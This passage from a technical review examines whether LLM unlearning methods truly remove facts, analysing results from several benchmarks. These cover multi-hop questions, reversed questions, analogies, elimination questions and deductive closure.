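| Llama-3.1-8B, famous people | 98.6 → 20.1 (20%) | 97.2 → 27.0 (28%) | 84.1 → 33.9 (40%) |
| Phi-4-mini, famous people | 94.1 → 23.1 (25%) | 92.6 → 30.3 (33%) | 78.4 → 37.3 (48%) |
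| Granite-3.2-8B, famous people | 98.2 → 19.8 (20%) | 96.9 → 27.2 (28%) | 80.4 → 32.7 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOFU's invented authors | 92.8 → 20.6 (22%) | 86.3 → 26.8 (31%) | 78.6 → 33.7 (43%) |

Before unlearning, every model was less accurate on questions with more hops. After unlearning, accuracy rose from one hop to two and again from two to three in 46 of the 48 combinations of method and test. The exceptions were two versions of DPO on TOFU. This reversal is good evidence that unlearning had less effect on the longer questions, since a general loss of ability should have hurt them at least as much as the short ones.

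The accuracy left after unlearning varied widely by method. On Llama and the famous people, ULD did best, leaving accuracies of 11.2%, 18.7% and 28.1% on one-, two- and three-hop questions. Task vectors did worst, leaving 28.3%, 44.5% and 54.1%. Even after ULD, a third of the original three-hop accuracy remained, and almost two-thirds remained after task vectors.

Using another name for an entity slightly increased the leak. When Shah and colleagues replaced the intermediate entity in two-hop questions with a known alias, the unlearned models' average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.4%, while the original model's rose from 97.2% to 97.4%. The increase appeared with all 12 unlearning methods and was largest for task vectors, at 5.2 points.

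There are two reasons for caution about these figures. First, each result is an average of three runs that each removed only 1% of the targets, because unlearning many people at once tends to ruin a model. For RWKU that is two people per run, and some people's facts may be much easier to remove than others'. Second, Shah and colleagues say they asked only questions that the original model could answer, yet its accuracy on three-hop questions was 84.1% rather than 100%. The filter may not have applied to the scores in the table, or the model may have answered inconsistently.

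The older tests had also detected some of the problem. RWKU's own forgetting test combines direct questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and adversarial prompts. The 12 unlearned models averaged 38.3% on it, about half the original model's 77.3%. This test and the multi-hop test ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so a developer who only wanted to choose the best method could have used either. Multi-hop questions add the most when a check would otherwise use only direct questions.

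### Where the removed fact sits in the chain

Choi and colleagues removed single facts, which could be any link in the chain, and kept the facts around them. The answer might be a city or a continent, and it often revealed the removed fact only by implication. Shah and colleagues instead removed all information about a person, who was usually the answer. A model that answers "Stephen King" when asked who created Jack Torrance directly names the person it was supposed to forget.

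Some of Shah and colleagues' questions continue past the target. One of their three-hop examples asks who is married to the author of the book about Jack Torrance. The answer is Tabitha King, and Stephen King is the bridge entity. This could explain part of the rise in accuracy with longer chains, because unlearning that makes "Stephen King" less likely does little to stop a model from writing "Tabitha King". If three-hop questions continue past the target more often than two-hop ones do, the comparison mixes the effect of chain length with that of the removed fact's position. Shah and colleagues do not give separate results for questions that end with the target and questions that continue past it.

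Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a third benchmark, *FaithUn*, from 664 Wikidata facts about 200 famous people. It contains 1,714 two-hop questions in which the fact to be removed always comes first. For example, they remove the fact that Hillary Clinton's father is Hugh Rodham, then ask where her father was born. They call it "superficial unlearning" when a method leaves such a question answerable or erases knowledge it should have kept.

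Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, also used Wikidata, with 254 two-hop and 63 three-hop questions in ordinary question form, written from 16 patterns. One pattern goes from a film to its director and then to the director's country. Every pattern ends in a place or a language. They used only direct questions for unlearning and held back all the others for testing.

Multi-hop questions are often easy to answer correctly without the removed fact. In one example from FaithUn, the removed fact is Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, and the multi-hop question is about the currency of her country. Gradient ascent with retain-set training left the model's score for "United States dollar" almost unchanged, at 0.5757 compared with 0.5756 before. But a model that knows DeGeneres as the host of an American talk show could choose the dollar without storing her citizenship separately, especially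 from three options. The answers to Shah and colleagues' questions are harder to guess, but a model may still associate Jack Torrance directly with Stephen King.

None of the four studies reports results for a reference model, although Shah and colleagues could have trained one for their TOFU experiment.

### When the direct question fails

The most informative figure would be the share of facts for which a model fails the direct question but answers the multi-hop question correctly. None of the four studies reports this share, but their results provide varying amounts of evidence about it.

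Choi and colleagues' totals give a rough lower limit. After NPO with retain-set training, Llama failed 33.2% of the direct questions but only 10.0% of the multi-hop ones. Suppose that each multi-hop question depends on one removed fact and that every fact appears equally often. Even if all the failed multi-hop questions belonged to facts that had failed directly, there would be

33.2% − 10.0% = 23.2%

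of multi-hop questions that the model got right although it failed the direct question. That is about 70% of the questions whose removed fact had failed. The same calculation for Phi gives 82%. Facts do not appear equally often in reality, and probing accuracy is generous, so these figures are approximate. They do suggest that the facts still available to a direct question cannot account for all the correct multi-hop answers.

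The corresponding excess in Shah and colleagues' results is smaller. Llama still answered 20.1% of the one-hop questions on average. If its correct multi-hop answers relied on those same facts, a direct test would miss only about 7 points of the two-hop accuracy and 14 points of the three-hop accuracy. Shah and colleagues selected cases in which the model failed the direct question but answered the two-hop question correctly, to study its layers. They do not report how common such cases were.

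They also tested their method on MUSE's Harry Potter books. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on both of MUSE's forgetting tests but answered 20.5% of two-hop and 26.4% of three-hop questions. This is weak evidence of a leak, because MUSE's retain set includes fan pages about the same books, and the model could legitimately have learned many of the answers from those pages.

FaithUn comes closer to ensuring that the model can no longer pick out the removed facts when asked directly. Yang, Kim and colleagues tested with three answer options and stopped unlearning once accuracy on the removed facts had fallen to 33%, which is chance. This threshold applies to the forget set as a whole rather than to each fact, but a set at chance accuracy should contain few facts that the model can still pick out directly.

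Their multi-hop score takes some unpacking. Let F be the model's accuracy, in percent, on multi-hop questions that depend on removed facts, and R its accuracy on those that depend on facts it should keep. The score is

M = ½ × [(100 − F) + R]

so the gap between the two accuracies is

R − F = 2 × (M − 50).

A score of 50 therefore means that the model does equally well on both kinds of question. For Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, M was 48.7 before unlearning. It was 49.5 after NPO, 53.1 after RMU and 53.2 after gradient ascent with retain-set training. The selective forgetting that these methods produced on direct questions hardly carried over to multi-hop questions. After gradient ascent with retain-set training, the model did only 6.4 points worse on multi-hop questions about removed facts than on those about other facts. The gap for direct questions was about 44 points, measured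 on reworded questions about the removed facts.

The score combines F and R, so it doesn't give the accuracy on removed facts. The sample was also small, as Yang, Kim and colleagues put only 33 facts (5% of the total) in the forget set.

KLUE, the paper's own method, updates only the 5% of neurons in certain layers that contribute most to the answers. It widened the multi-hop gap to 16.3 points on Gemma-2 2B and 21.0 on the 9B version. On Llama-3.2 3B the gap was only 8.0 points, no better than with a version of DPO.

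Dahal and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B are the clearest case of multi-hop answers surviving unlearning when direct answers do not. They report one minus ROUGE-L recall, which is converted to recall here. Gradient ascent reduced recall on direct questions from 74.7% to 1.5%, but recall on multi-hop questions fell only from 41.8% to 22.2%, so more than half of it survived. Facts that the model could still state directly cannot explain the remaining multi-hop recall, though lucky guesses at countries and languages might explain some of it.

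The amount of multi-hop recall left after unlearning depended on the question format. On fill-in-the-blank versions, gradient ascent reduced direct recall from 71.6% to 3.2% and multi-hop recall from 64.4% to 13.1%, leaving only about a fifth of the original multi-hop recall. Mistral's low starting score on multi-hop questions is odd, because Dahal and colleagues say they kept only questions the original models answered correctly.

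A model can also fail the direct question without having lost the fact completely. As *Do LLMs Really Forget?* points out, models may store some facts only partially or with uncertainty, and such a fact could still change the answer to a multi-hop question.

### Cases where both answers disappear

Unlearning can remove multi-hop answers along with direct ones. On Mistral-7B, NPO reduced recall to 0.8% on direct questions and 0.2% on multi-hop ones. Recall on retained facts was 71.7%, slightly higher than before, so the drop was not due to general damage to the model. Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, combines NPO with training on the ten most closely related facts, which the model must keep. It reduced multi-hop recall to 0.1% and raised recall on retained facts to 83.9%.

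The result for NPO did not carry over to Llama-3-8B, where NPO reduced direct recall from 92.6% to 36.5% but multi-hop recall only from 88.8% to 59.4%. Llama-3-8B therefore kept two-thirds of its multi-hop recall, while the other model lost nearly all of its recall, even though the learning rate was tuned for each model. A developer cannot safely assume that a method that passes a multi-hop test on one model will pass it on another.

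NEDS apparently succeeded on Llama too, with zero recall on both direct and multi-hop questions, but another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on this result. That experiment tested how badly chosen related facts affect NEDS. In the version with no errors introduced, recall was about 94% on direct questions and 78% on multi-hop ones. These figures should have been close to the main result, since the experiment used the same model and benchmark, with 400 questions.

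The model's internal probabilities also changed much less than its written answers. Llama's mean probability for the correct answer to multi-hop questions fell from 0.88 to 0.75 after NEDS. If both measurements are right, the model had stopped writing the answers while still assigning them fairly high probability. These probabilities fit hidden knowledge better than removed knowledge, although Dahal and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the knowledge is "removed, not hidden".

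Even the Mistral results don't show whether the model can still chain retained facts, because GONE tests retained knowledge only with one-hop questions. A model that had lost the ability to chain facts about films and their directors could score perfectly on both forgetting and retention. Choi and colleagues checked for this by also asking multi-hop questions about retained facts.

A model can also stop answering both direct and multi-hop questions because it refuses. Dahal and colleagues prompted Llama to refuse, telling it that it did not know the answer. Recall fell to zero on direct questions and 5.0% on multi-hop ones. But the model refused 71.5% of the time, and its recall on retained facts fell from 72.8% to 27.3%. The knowledge was still in the weights, and removing the prompt would have restored the answers.

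### Larger and newer models

The overall pattern appears in several model families, including Llama, Phi, Gemma, Granite and, for some methods, Mistral. The newest models tested are Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.2, both from early 2025.

None of the four studies tested a model with more than nine billion parameters, and today's leading models are far better at combining facts. Leaks might be worse in those models, because a model that reasons well can do more with a fact that unlearning has only weakened. The only comparison of sizes within a family, between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2, had mixed results. With gradient ascent and retain-set training, the gap between retained and removed multi-hop questions shrank from 6.4 points in the smaller model to 1.4 in the larger, so unlearning became less selective. With a version of DPO that teaches the model a wrong answer, the gap grew from 5.8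 to 10.9 points.

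## Do analogies, reversed questions and other inferences reveal removed facts?

Sometimes they do, but no single kind of question reveals removed facts reliably. A question that reveals a fact after one unlearning method may fail after another method, or after the same method on another model. Several of the tests also include questions that a model can answer without the removed fact. The only evidence on analogies is one small experiment, which shows almost nothing.

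### Six kinds of inference

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, from August 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group compared chains with five other kinds of inference:

- Chaining two facts. Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe, so he held citizenship in Europe.
- Applying a rule to a case. Every Seeker in Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books, has to catch a ball called the Snitch. Harry is a Seeker, so that is his job.
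- Swapping equivalent names. Lord Voldemort went to Hogwarts and is the same person as Tom Riddle, so Tom Riddle went to Hogwarts.
- Intersecting conditions. Hedwig is an owl and Pigwidgeon is an owl, so that is what they have in common.
- Eliminating alternatives. The Minister for Magic is either Fudge or Scrimgeour. It isn't Scrimgeour, so it is Fudge.
- Reasoning back from a false consequence. Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic. Somebody doesn't learn it, so that person is not Dumbledore's student.

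All of these examples except Voldemort's come from the benchmark. The Dumbledore question states the rule and also says that the person won't learn advanced magic, so anyone can draw the conclusion without having read the books. If the other backward-reasoning questions work the same way, they test logic more than memory. The elimination questions may have a milder version of this problem, since naming the candidates narrows down the answer.

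To build the questions, the Tsinghua team first matched facts that fit each structure. For example, an intersection needs two subjects with the same relation and object. OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned each match into a question that didn't state the removed fact. For Louis Joseph, it was instructed to ask about the continent without mentioning France.

A second language model split each question back into direct questions, and the team discarded the question if the split skipped a step or introduced an unrelated entity. Another model checked that each question had only one clear answer. Three graduates reviewed a sample of 50 questions per structure and gave average quality scores above 98 out of 100. None of these checks would detect a question that a model can answer without the removed fact.

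The finished benchmark has 500 questions per structure based on MQuAKE's facts and a smaller set based on the Harry Potter books.

### Measuring the loss

The team's main score, forget quality, is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning)

Forget quality is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives a score of 75%. A score of zero means accuracy did not change, and a negative score means it rose. Dividing by the original accuracy makes sense because accuracy varied between questions even before unlearning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, initially answered 82.9% of the direct MQuAKE questions correctly but only 65.8% of the indirect ones.

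It is tempting to read 100% as the ideal, but the right target depends on how often a reference model would answer correctly, and the team did not test one. Suppose an elimination question leaves two candidates, so that a model without the fact can guess correctly half the time. If the original model's accuracy was 65.8%, perfect unlearning would score only

1 − 50 / 65.8 = 24%.

A score of about 30% on elimination could therefore mean that the model retains most of the knowledge or none of it.

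### Results on Llama

The team tested six methods. Gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and RMU are common in the unlearning literature. The two newer methods are PALU, which evens out the probabilities of the model's most likely next words at the points where a sensitive answer would begin, and attention shifting, which trains the model to pay less attention to important words in the forget set. The table gives forget quality in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

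| Method | Direct | Chain | Rule | Other name | Intersection | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vectors | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
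| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

Task vectors did fairly well on direct questions and better on chains, but they removed only 27.6% of the accuracy on backward reasoning. NPO's score fell from 71.9% on direct questions to 26.8% on backward ones. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would have missed both results.

The backward questions less clearly expose a leak, because the Dumbledore question reveals so much. Gradient ascent removed 88.6% of the accuracy on these questions. It may have erased the facts more thoroughly than NPO did, or it may have damaged the model's ability to reason.

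PALU shows almost the reverse pattern. It scored 78.6% on elimination but only 21.0% on direct questions, so Llama could still answer about 65% of the direct questions. The model probably still had many of the facts but could no longer answer elimination questions, since missing facts cannot account for most of its failures on them.

General damage may explain this for PALU, which roughly halved Llama's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It does not explain RMU's similar profile, because Llama kept 99.2% of its BIG-Bench Hard score after RMU. (The team also reports an overall forget quality of 93.0% for PALU on Llama, higher than any of PALU's scores in the table, so these figures may come from different runs.)

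### Larger models

The tests also covered two larger open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Each cell below gives forget quality in percent for the 14B model, then the 32B model.

| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 / 17.6 | 24.1 / 34.1 | 7.4 / 17.6 | 84.0 / 55.5 |
| NPO | 28.4 / 58.9 | 25.3 / 65.9 | 4.7 / 15.9 | 51.9 / 41.8 |
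| Task vectors | 60.9 / 69.0 | 70.5 / 76.8 | 25.8 / 31.6 | 40.6 / 52.1 |
| PALU | 80.4 / 61.9 | 67.4 / 47.9 | 79.8 / 24.1 | −0.9 / 11.6 |
| RMU | 17.7 / 50.7 | 21.5 / 49.4 | 14.3 / 29.5 | 31.1 / 33.6 |
| Attention shifting | 56.5 / 16.1 | 39.8 / 10.5 | 78.5 / 35.6 | 65.1 / 14.4 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors do poorly most consistently on elimination, which was one of the two lowest-scoring indirect structures for all three methods on all three models. If the questions don't reveal too much of the answer, this is the benchmark's best evidence that direct tests miss knowledge the models retain.

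The other patterns are much less stable across models. NPO was weakest on backward reasoning on Llama, but on Qwen3-14B it reduced accuracy more on that structure than on any other. PALU's elimination score stayed high on the 14B model but dropped to 24.1% on the 32B one.

Even chains did not consistently survive unlearning better than direct answers. Forget quality was lower on chains in ten of the 18 combinations of method and model, and higher in the other eight. The earlier multi-hop experiments found a much clearer difference.

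These results provide little evidence about whether larger models leak more, because the team tuned each method separately for each model. They did this because settings that worked on one model could badly damage another. Gradient ascent removed 72.0% of Llama's direct accuracy and 17.6% of Qwen3-32B's, but the Qwen3-32B run may have been gentler.

### What a negative score means

After attention shifting, Llama's accuracy on rule questions rose by 54.8%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the original model must have answered at most 64.6% of these questions correctly. The benchmark therefore included many questions the model got wrong before unlearning, and some of the gain must have come from those.

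A negative score does not show that the model knows the removed facts better than before. Training meant to protect the retain set may have made the model better at answering questions in general, which is probably why Choi and colleagues' Phi model improved on multi-hop questions after unlearning. The model may also have started to answer in a form that the grader, another language model, accepted more often. If the questions could be answered by logic alone, the improvement might be unrelated to the removed facts.

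Small negative scores could be noise. With 500 questions and an original accuracy of about 65%, chance alone could move the score by roughly nine points in either direction. PALU's −0.9% on Qwen3-14B is well within that range, but the large negative scores for attention shifting are outside it.

A large negative score means that unlearning failed to make that kind of question harder to answer. In this case, though, a direct test would also have revealed the failure, since Llama kept 94.2% of its direct accuracy after attention shifting. Results are more worrying when direct accuracy fell a lot but indirect accuracy did not, as with NPO on elimination.

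### Reversed questions and other names

UGBench, the benchmark in *Erasing Without Remembering*, stays closer to the removed fact. Suppose a model has unlearned that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. UGBench has four ways to check:

- a rephrased question, "Which person is Prince Charles's son?";
- a question with another name for the subject, "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?";
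- a reversed question, "Who is the father of Prince William?";
- a question that needs a further fact, such as the birthday of Prince Charles's son. The benchmark calls this "one-hop reasoning", but it chains two facts and is therefore a multi-hop question.

A correct answer to the reversed question gives away the whole removed fact, since the question supplies William and the answer supplies Charles.

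The researchers used ZsRE, a question-answering dataset common in knowledge editing, for all but the rephrased questions. The forget sets contained 96 items for reversed questions, 73 for other names and 259 for chains. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.3B, a small Microsoft model, on the data and applied 13 unlearning methods. They also trained a reference model. The table shows ROUGE-L recall, in percent.

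| Question | Reference model | Range across the 13 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 50.4 | 81.8–96.8 |
| Other name | 50.4 | 64.8–97.2 |
| Two facts chained | 49.1 | 81.7–99.4 |

Every method left the model far above the reference on reversed and chained questions. On questions that used other names for the subject, the lowest score was 64.8%, from a prompt that told the model to behave as if it had never known about the subject. PERMU, the researchers' own method, trains the model to answer as it would if the question's key words were garbled. It reduced recall on reversed questions only to 74.0%.

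These gaps show that the model retained something from the forget set, but not that it had lost the direct answers. The researchers do not give direct scores alongside these results, and many of the methods may have removed very little. After each of the 13 methods, Llama-2-7B still had a recall of at least 87% on the original wording of their Harry Potter questions, compared with 43.8% for the reference model.

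The reference scores for reversed questions and other names are identical to two decimal places on every measure. Two separate tests are very unlikely to agree that closely, so one row may be a copying error.

The high scores on reversed questions are surprising because a language model that learns "A is B" from text often cannot answer a question that starts from B. If the fine-tuning data included the reversed questions, the model would have learned each direction separately, and removing one would leave the other in place. The model could then name William's father without inferring anything from the removed fact.

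One UGBench experiment compares direct and indirect questions, using eight unlearning methods, including PERMU, on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model. Recall of the removed facts was 56 to 63% for direct questions and 72 to 76% for chained ones, with a gap of 13 to 18 points for every method. Rephrasing changed recall much less, by −1.3 to +4.8 points. The gap fits the earlier finding that chains survive unlearning better, but without scores from before unlearning, it is impossible to say how much of the gap was already there.

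On TOFU, rephrased questions scored lower than the originals. With 5% of the authors in the forget set, this was true for all 13 methods on Llama-2-7B. After gradient ascent, recall was 73.2% on the original questions and 46.0% on the rephrased ones, compared with 39.6% and 35.8% for the reference model, so the original wording revealed more even relative to the reference.

An average like this can still hide individual leaks. After unlearning with ULD, the model answered that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was known for travelogues, but it gave the correct answer, French literature, when the researchers reworded the question.

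### Analogies

*Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (Joshi, Saha and colleagues, 2024) reports the only experiment with analogies. It presents the information from *TOFU* (Maini and Lipton, 2024), a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, in new formats. In the analogy format, the model is given one author and that author's birthplace, then a second author, and must supply the second author's birthplace. If the second author is in the forget set, a correct answer might show that the model still has the fact.

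Joshi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with 200 four-option analogies about authors in the forget set. A model that had never been trained on the authors got 37.0% right, and training on them raised this only to 40.5%. Accuracy after unlearning with each of three versions of gradient ascent was between 33.5% and 41.0%. With 200 questions, differences of up to about ten points could easily be due to chance.

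On the larger set of 3,800 analogies about retained authors, the untrained model got 42.8% right and the trained one 42.0%. Because the test did not distinguish a model that had learned about the authors from one that hadn't, it could not show whether unlearning worked. On direct questions, though, training had raised the model's ROUGE score from 40.3% to 92.6%.

The design of the questions explains some of this. Joshi and colleagues took the wrong answer options from other relations. In their example, the pairs match authors with their writing styles, and the options are "vivid imagery", an award, a genre and a theme. A model can pick "vivid imagery" without knowing anything about the author, because it is the only style. The example prompt also pairs the author's name with "vivid imagery", so the model can copy the answer.

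It is therefore still unclear whether unlearned facts survive in analogies. A better test would offer four answers of the same type, such as four birthplaces, and keep the target author out of the worked examples. Before unlearning anything, researchers would also need to show that training on the authors improves the score.

### Odd-one-out and reading comprehension

Joshi and colleagues ask the model to pick the odd one out of four statements about different authors, three from the retain set and one from the forget set, or the reverse. Statements about forgotten authors should be unfamiliar to a model that has truly forgotten them, so a higher score here would suggest better unlearning.

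Scores differed little between models. The untrained Llama-2-7B model got 22.5% right, the trained model 21.0%, and the unlearned models between 20.5 and 22.5%, all slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt did not tell the model to look for unfamiliar authors, and the model had no obvious reason to treat unfamiliarity as the relevant difference. The test is also quite different from the elimination questions, which involve using a removed fact to rule out an answer.

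The comprehension test checks whether unlearning has removed too much. The model answers questions about a passage that contains the facts about an author. Because the answers are in the passage, unlearning should not affect how well the model does.

For gradient ascent with training on the retain set, it lowered the ROUGE score of written answers from 56.6% to 17.1% for forgotten authors and from 56.7% to 26.3% for retained ones. On some ordinary questions without a passage, the model just repeated the word "love".

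When given the passage and four options, however, the same model still chose the right answer about a forgotten author 66.6% of the time, compared with 70.8% before unlearning. Because it could usually recognise answers that it often could not write, its failure to write an answer to a direct question is weak evidence that it had lost the fact.

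## Can a removed fact be deduced from the facts that remain?

A removed fact can often be deduced from the facts that remain, at least when something other than the unlearned model does the deducing. In two studies that removed facts from small open models, the remaining facts usually still implied the removed ones, unless unlearning had also destroyed a good deal of other knowledge. One study used a rule-based program to make the deductions, and the other used a separate language model. Neither tested whether the unlearned model could deduce the removed facts itself.

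### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues proposed deep unlearning in October 2024. In their family example, the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt. It follows from the marriage fact (Camila's husband is Xavier) and the father fact (Wyatt's father is Xavier). The rule that connects them is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

X, Y and Z stand for any three people, and ∧ means "and". If Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. The framework treats every rule as certain, even though Y could be X's stepchild.

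Let K be all the facts the model has before unlearning and R the set of rules. The deductive closure, Ω(K, R), contains K and everything that follows from it when the rules are applied repeatedly until they produce nothing new. If an unlearning method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K \ U means the facts in K that are not in U. If the method removes k but the rules can still produce it, Wu and colleagues call the result superficial unlearning. This is a stricter standard than retraining, because a model retrained without the target would still have the marriage and father facts.

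Deleting everything would satisfy the definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal removal set. Removing such a set blocks every deduction of the target, but putting back any one of its facts makes the target available again. The family example has two:

- the target and the marriage fact;
- the target and the father fact.

Removing all three facts would also work, but that set is not minimal, because either the marriage fact or the father fact could safely be kept.

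### Scoring a removal

Recall measures how much of a minimal removal set the method has removed. Since there may be several such sets, it uses the one that gives the highest score:

recall = max over U\* of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|,

where U\* is a minimal removal set and the bars count facts. A method that removes only the target has removed one of the two facts in either set, so its recall is 1/2, or 50%.

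Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps:

accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| / |K \ U\*|.

In the example, only one fact lies outside the chosen set, and the method leaves it alone, so accuracy is 100%.

A method can have high recall without blocking the deduction. Suppose the model also knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, and a second rule derives the father fact from this. Removing the target and the father fact is no longer enough, because the second rule recovers the father fact. The minimal removal sets are now the target with the marriage fact, and the target with both facts about Xavier and Wyatt. A method that removes the target and the father fact removes 1/2 of the smaller set and 2/3 of the larger one. Its recall is the higher of the two, 67%, although the rules still produce the target in two steps.

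If recall is below 100%, the target can still be deduced, because any removal that blocks every deduction must contain at least one complete minimal set and therefore has a recall of 100%.

### Finding the removal sets

Exact recall is hard to compute because a target may follow from the other facts in many ways, and a removal has to break every one of them. With ten separate derivations of two facts each, there are already 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pick one fact from each. The choices also affect each other, since a fact picked for removal may itself follow from others. Wu and colleagues note that the exact problem can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. They use a random search instead:

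1. The program puts the target on a removal list.
2. It finds every way to derive the target. For each derivation that the list does not already break, it picks one of the facts used and adds it to the list.
3. It does the same for each added fact, in case that fact can be derived again.
4. It then goes through the list and takes off any fact whose return would not make the target deducible.
5. It repeats the search with different random choices and scores the unlearning method against the set that overlaps most with what the method removed.

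The search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets for more than half of the facts in the dataset. The search can still miss the best match, in which case the true recall is higher than reported.

### The family experiment

Wu and colleagues invented their data because real databases of facts were too patchy. One database, for example, listed some countries as neighbours of others but not the other way round. The invented data cover 100 people over four generations, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs). There are 48 rules about family relationships.

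The researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on all 700 facts. They then tried to remove 55 target facts, one at a time, with five targets for each of 11 kinds of relationship. For each target, they tried several strengths of gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method called Who's Harry Potter. The last method compares the model with a copy overtrained on the target and makes the words that the copy favours less likely.

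The table gives results, in percent, for the two larger models. The recall columns use settings that kept accuracy at 80% or more, and the accuracy columns use settings that reached at least 80% recall.

| Method | Recall, Llama-2-7B | Recall, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 75 | 73 | 77 | 72 |
| NPO | 70 | 44 | 69 | 74 |
| Task vectors | 58 | 48 | 64 | 63 |

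No method averaged at least 80% on both measures for any of the four models. The Who's Harry Potter method did worst, with accuracies of 7 to 21%, because its recall levelled off at a low value no matter how strongly the researchers applied it.

Even 80% accuracy and 80% recall would have been a poor result, because that accuracy means losing about 140 other facts to remove one, and that recall leaves the target deducible. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss, but the difficulty is in removing the supporting facts too, because preventing the deduction of a single target can require removing more than ten facts.

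The methods may not have been finding those supporting facts at all. At a recall of at least 80%, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts on the two Llama models but only about 60% of the family relationships. Wu and colleagues suggest that family facts suffer more because they resemble the targets. If a method removed the target and lost 40% of the other family facts at random, it would on average remove

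(1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 46%

of a ten-fact removal set. Because recall uses the best match among several sets, chance would produce an even higher score than that. Some of the recall in the table is therefore probably general damage that happened to hit the right facts.

Wu and colleagues report that gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors worked better on the larger models, and suggest that those models better grasp how facts are related. The methods did have higher accuracy on the larger models, but task vectors had a recall of 61% on GPT2-XL and only 58% and 48% on the Llama models. The models also came from different families, and the larger ones had lower learning rates, so size is not the only possible explanation.

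Two details of the setup add some uncertainty. The test questions name both people and ask for the relationship, as in "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?" There are only 11 relationships, and "child", "father" and "mother" are the most common, so a model could sometimes guess correctly. Also, two of the ten rules printed for deducing a child are wrong. One implies that if A's daughter is B's wife, then B is A's child, when B is actually A's son-in-law. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used the rule, some removal sets include facts that matter only for false deductions.

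This early work used models that are now far behind the best ones. A later version of the paper adds a measure called Success-DU and tests on real-world facts from MQuAKE.

### Facts that a model only half believes

Fixed rules work for family relationships, but most evidence about the world is less certain. Suppose a model has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Those facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper that shares some authors with the family study, replaces the rules with a judge and records the model's confidence in each fact.

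To measure confidence, the researchers ask the model whether a triple is correct and read off the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They first rescale these so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They then calculate the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. The model counts as having a fact if "Yes" is the most likely answer and H is at most 1.

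A model that assigns 90% probability to "Yes" and 5% to each of the other two answers has an entropy of 0.57, so the fact counts. The threshold is less intuitive in the middle of the range. If "Yes" gets 60% and "No" gets 40%, the entropy is 0.97 and the fact counts. If "Yes" stays at 60% but the other two answers get 20% each, the entropy rises to 1.37 and the fact no longer counts, even though "Yes" is just as likely and has a bigger lead.

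#### The supporting subgraph

The researchers call the set of facts that might reveal the target a supporting subgraph. They take candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million triples built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

1. Starting from the subject of the removed fact, a program finds nearby entities in the database and asks the unlearned model about possible relations to each of them.
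2. It keeps the triples that pass the entropy test and repeats the process from the entities it has reached.
3. It checks which of these entities the model connects to the object of the removed fact.
4. It discards everything that is not on a path from subject to object. Paths can be up to three facts long.

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then reads the triples and their entropies and rates how well they support the target, from 0 (no logical path) to 5 (strong support). It is instructed to treat the triples as true and to use no outside knowledge. The researchers read its reasoning on 50 subgraphs and found it followed these instructions every time.

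The researchers also compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students and found a strong correlation. Some disagreements cast doubt on the human ratings. In one case, a student gave a score of 0 after overlooking the target itself among the 47 triples. In another, a student gave a 4 and the judge a 1 to the claim that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The supporting chain placed Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, that county in the town of Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. The researchers say the judge missed a chain of inference, but a county cannot be inside one of its own towns, so the lower score seems more reasonable. The example also shows that the "facts" extracted from a model can be false.

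#### The effectiveness score

The Unlearning Effectiveness Score (UES) is the average proportional fall in the judge's rating:

UES = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before.

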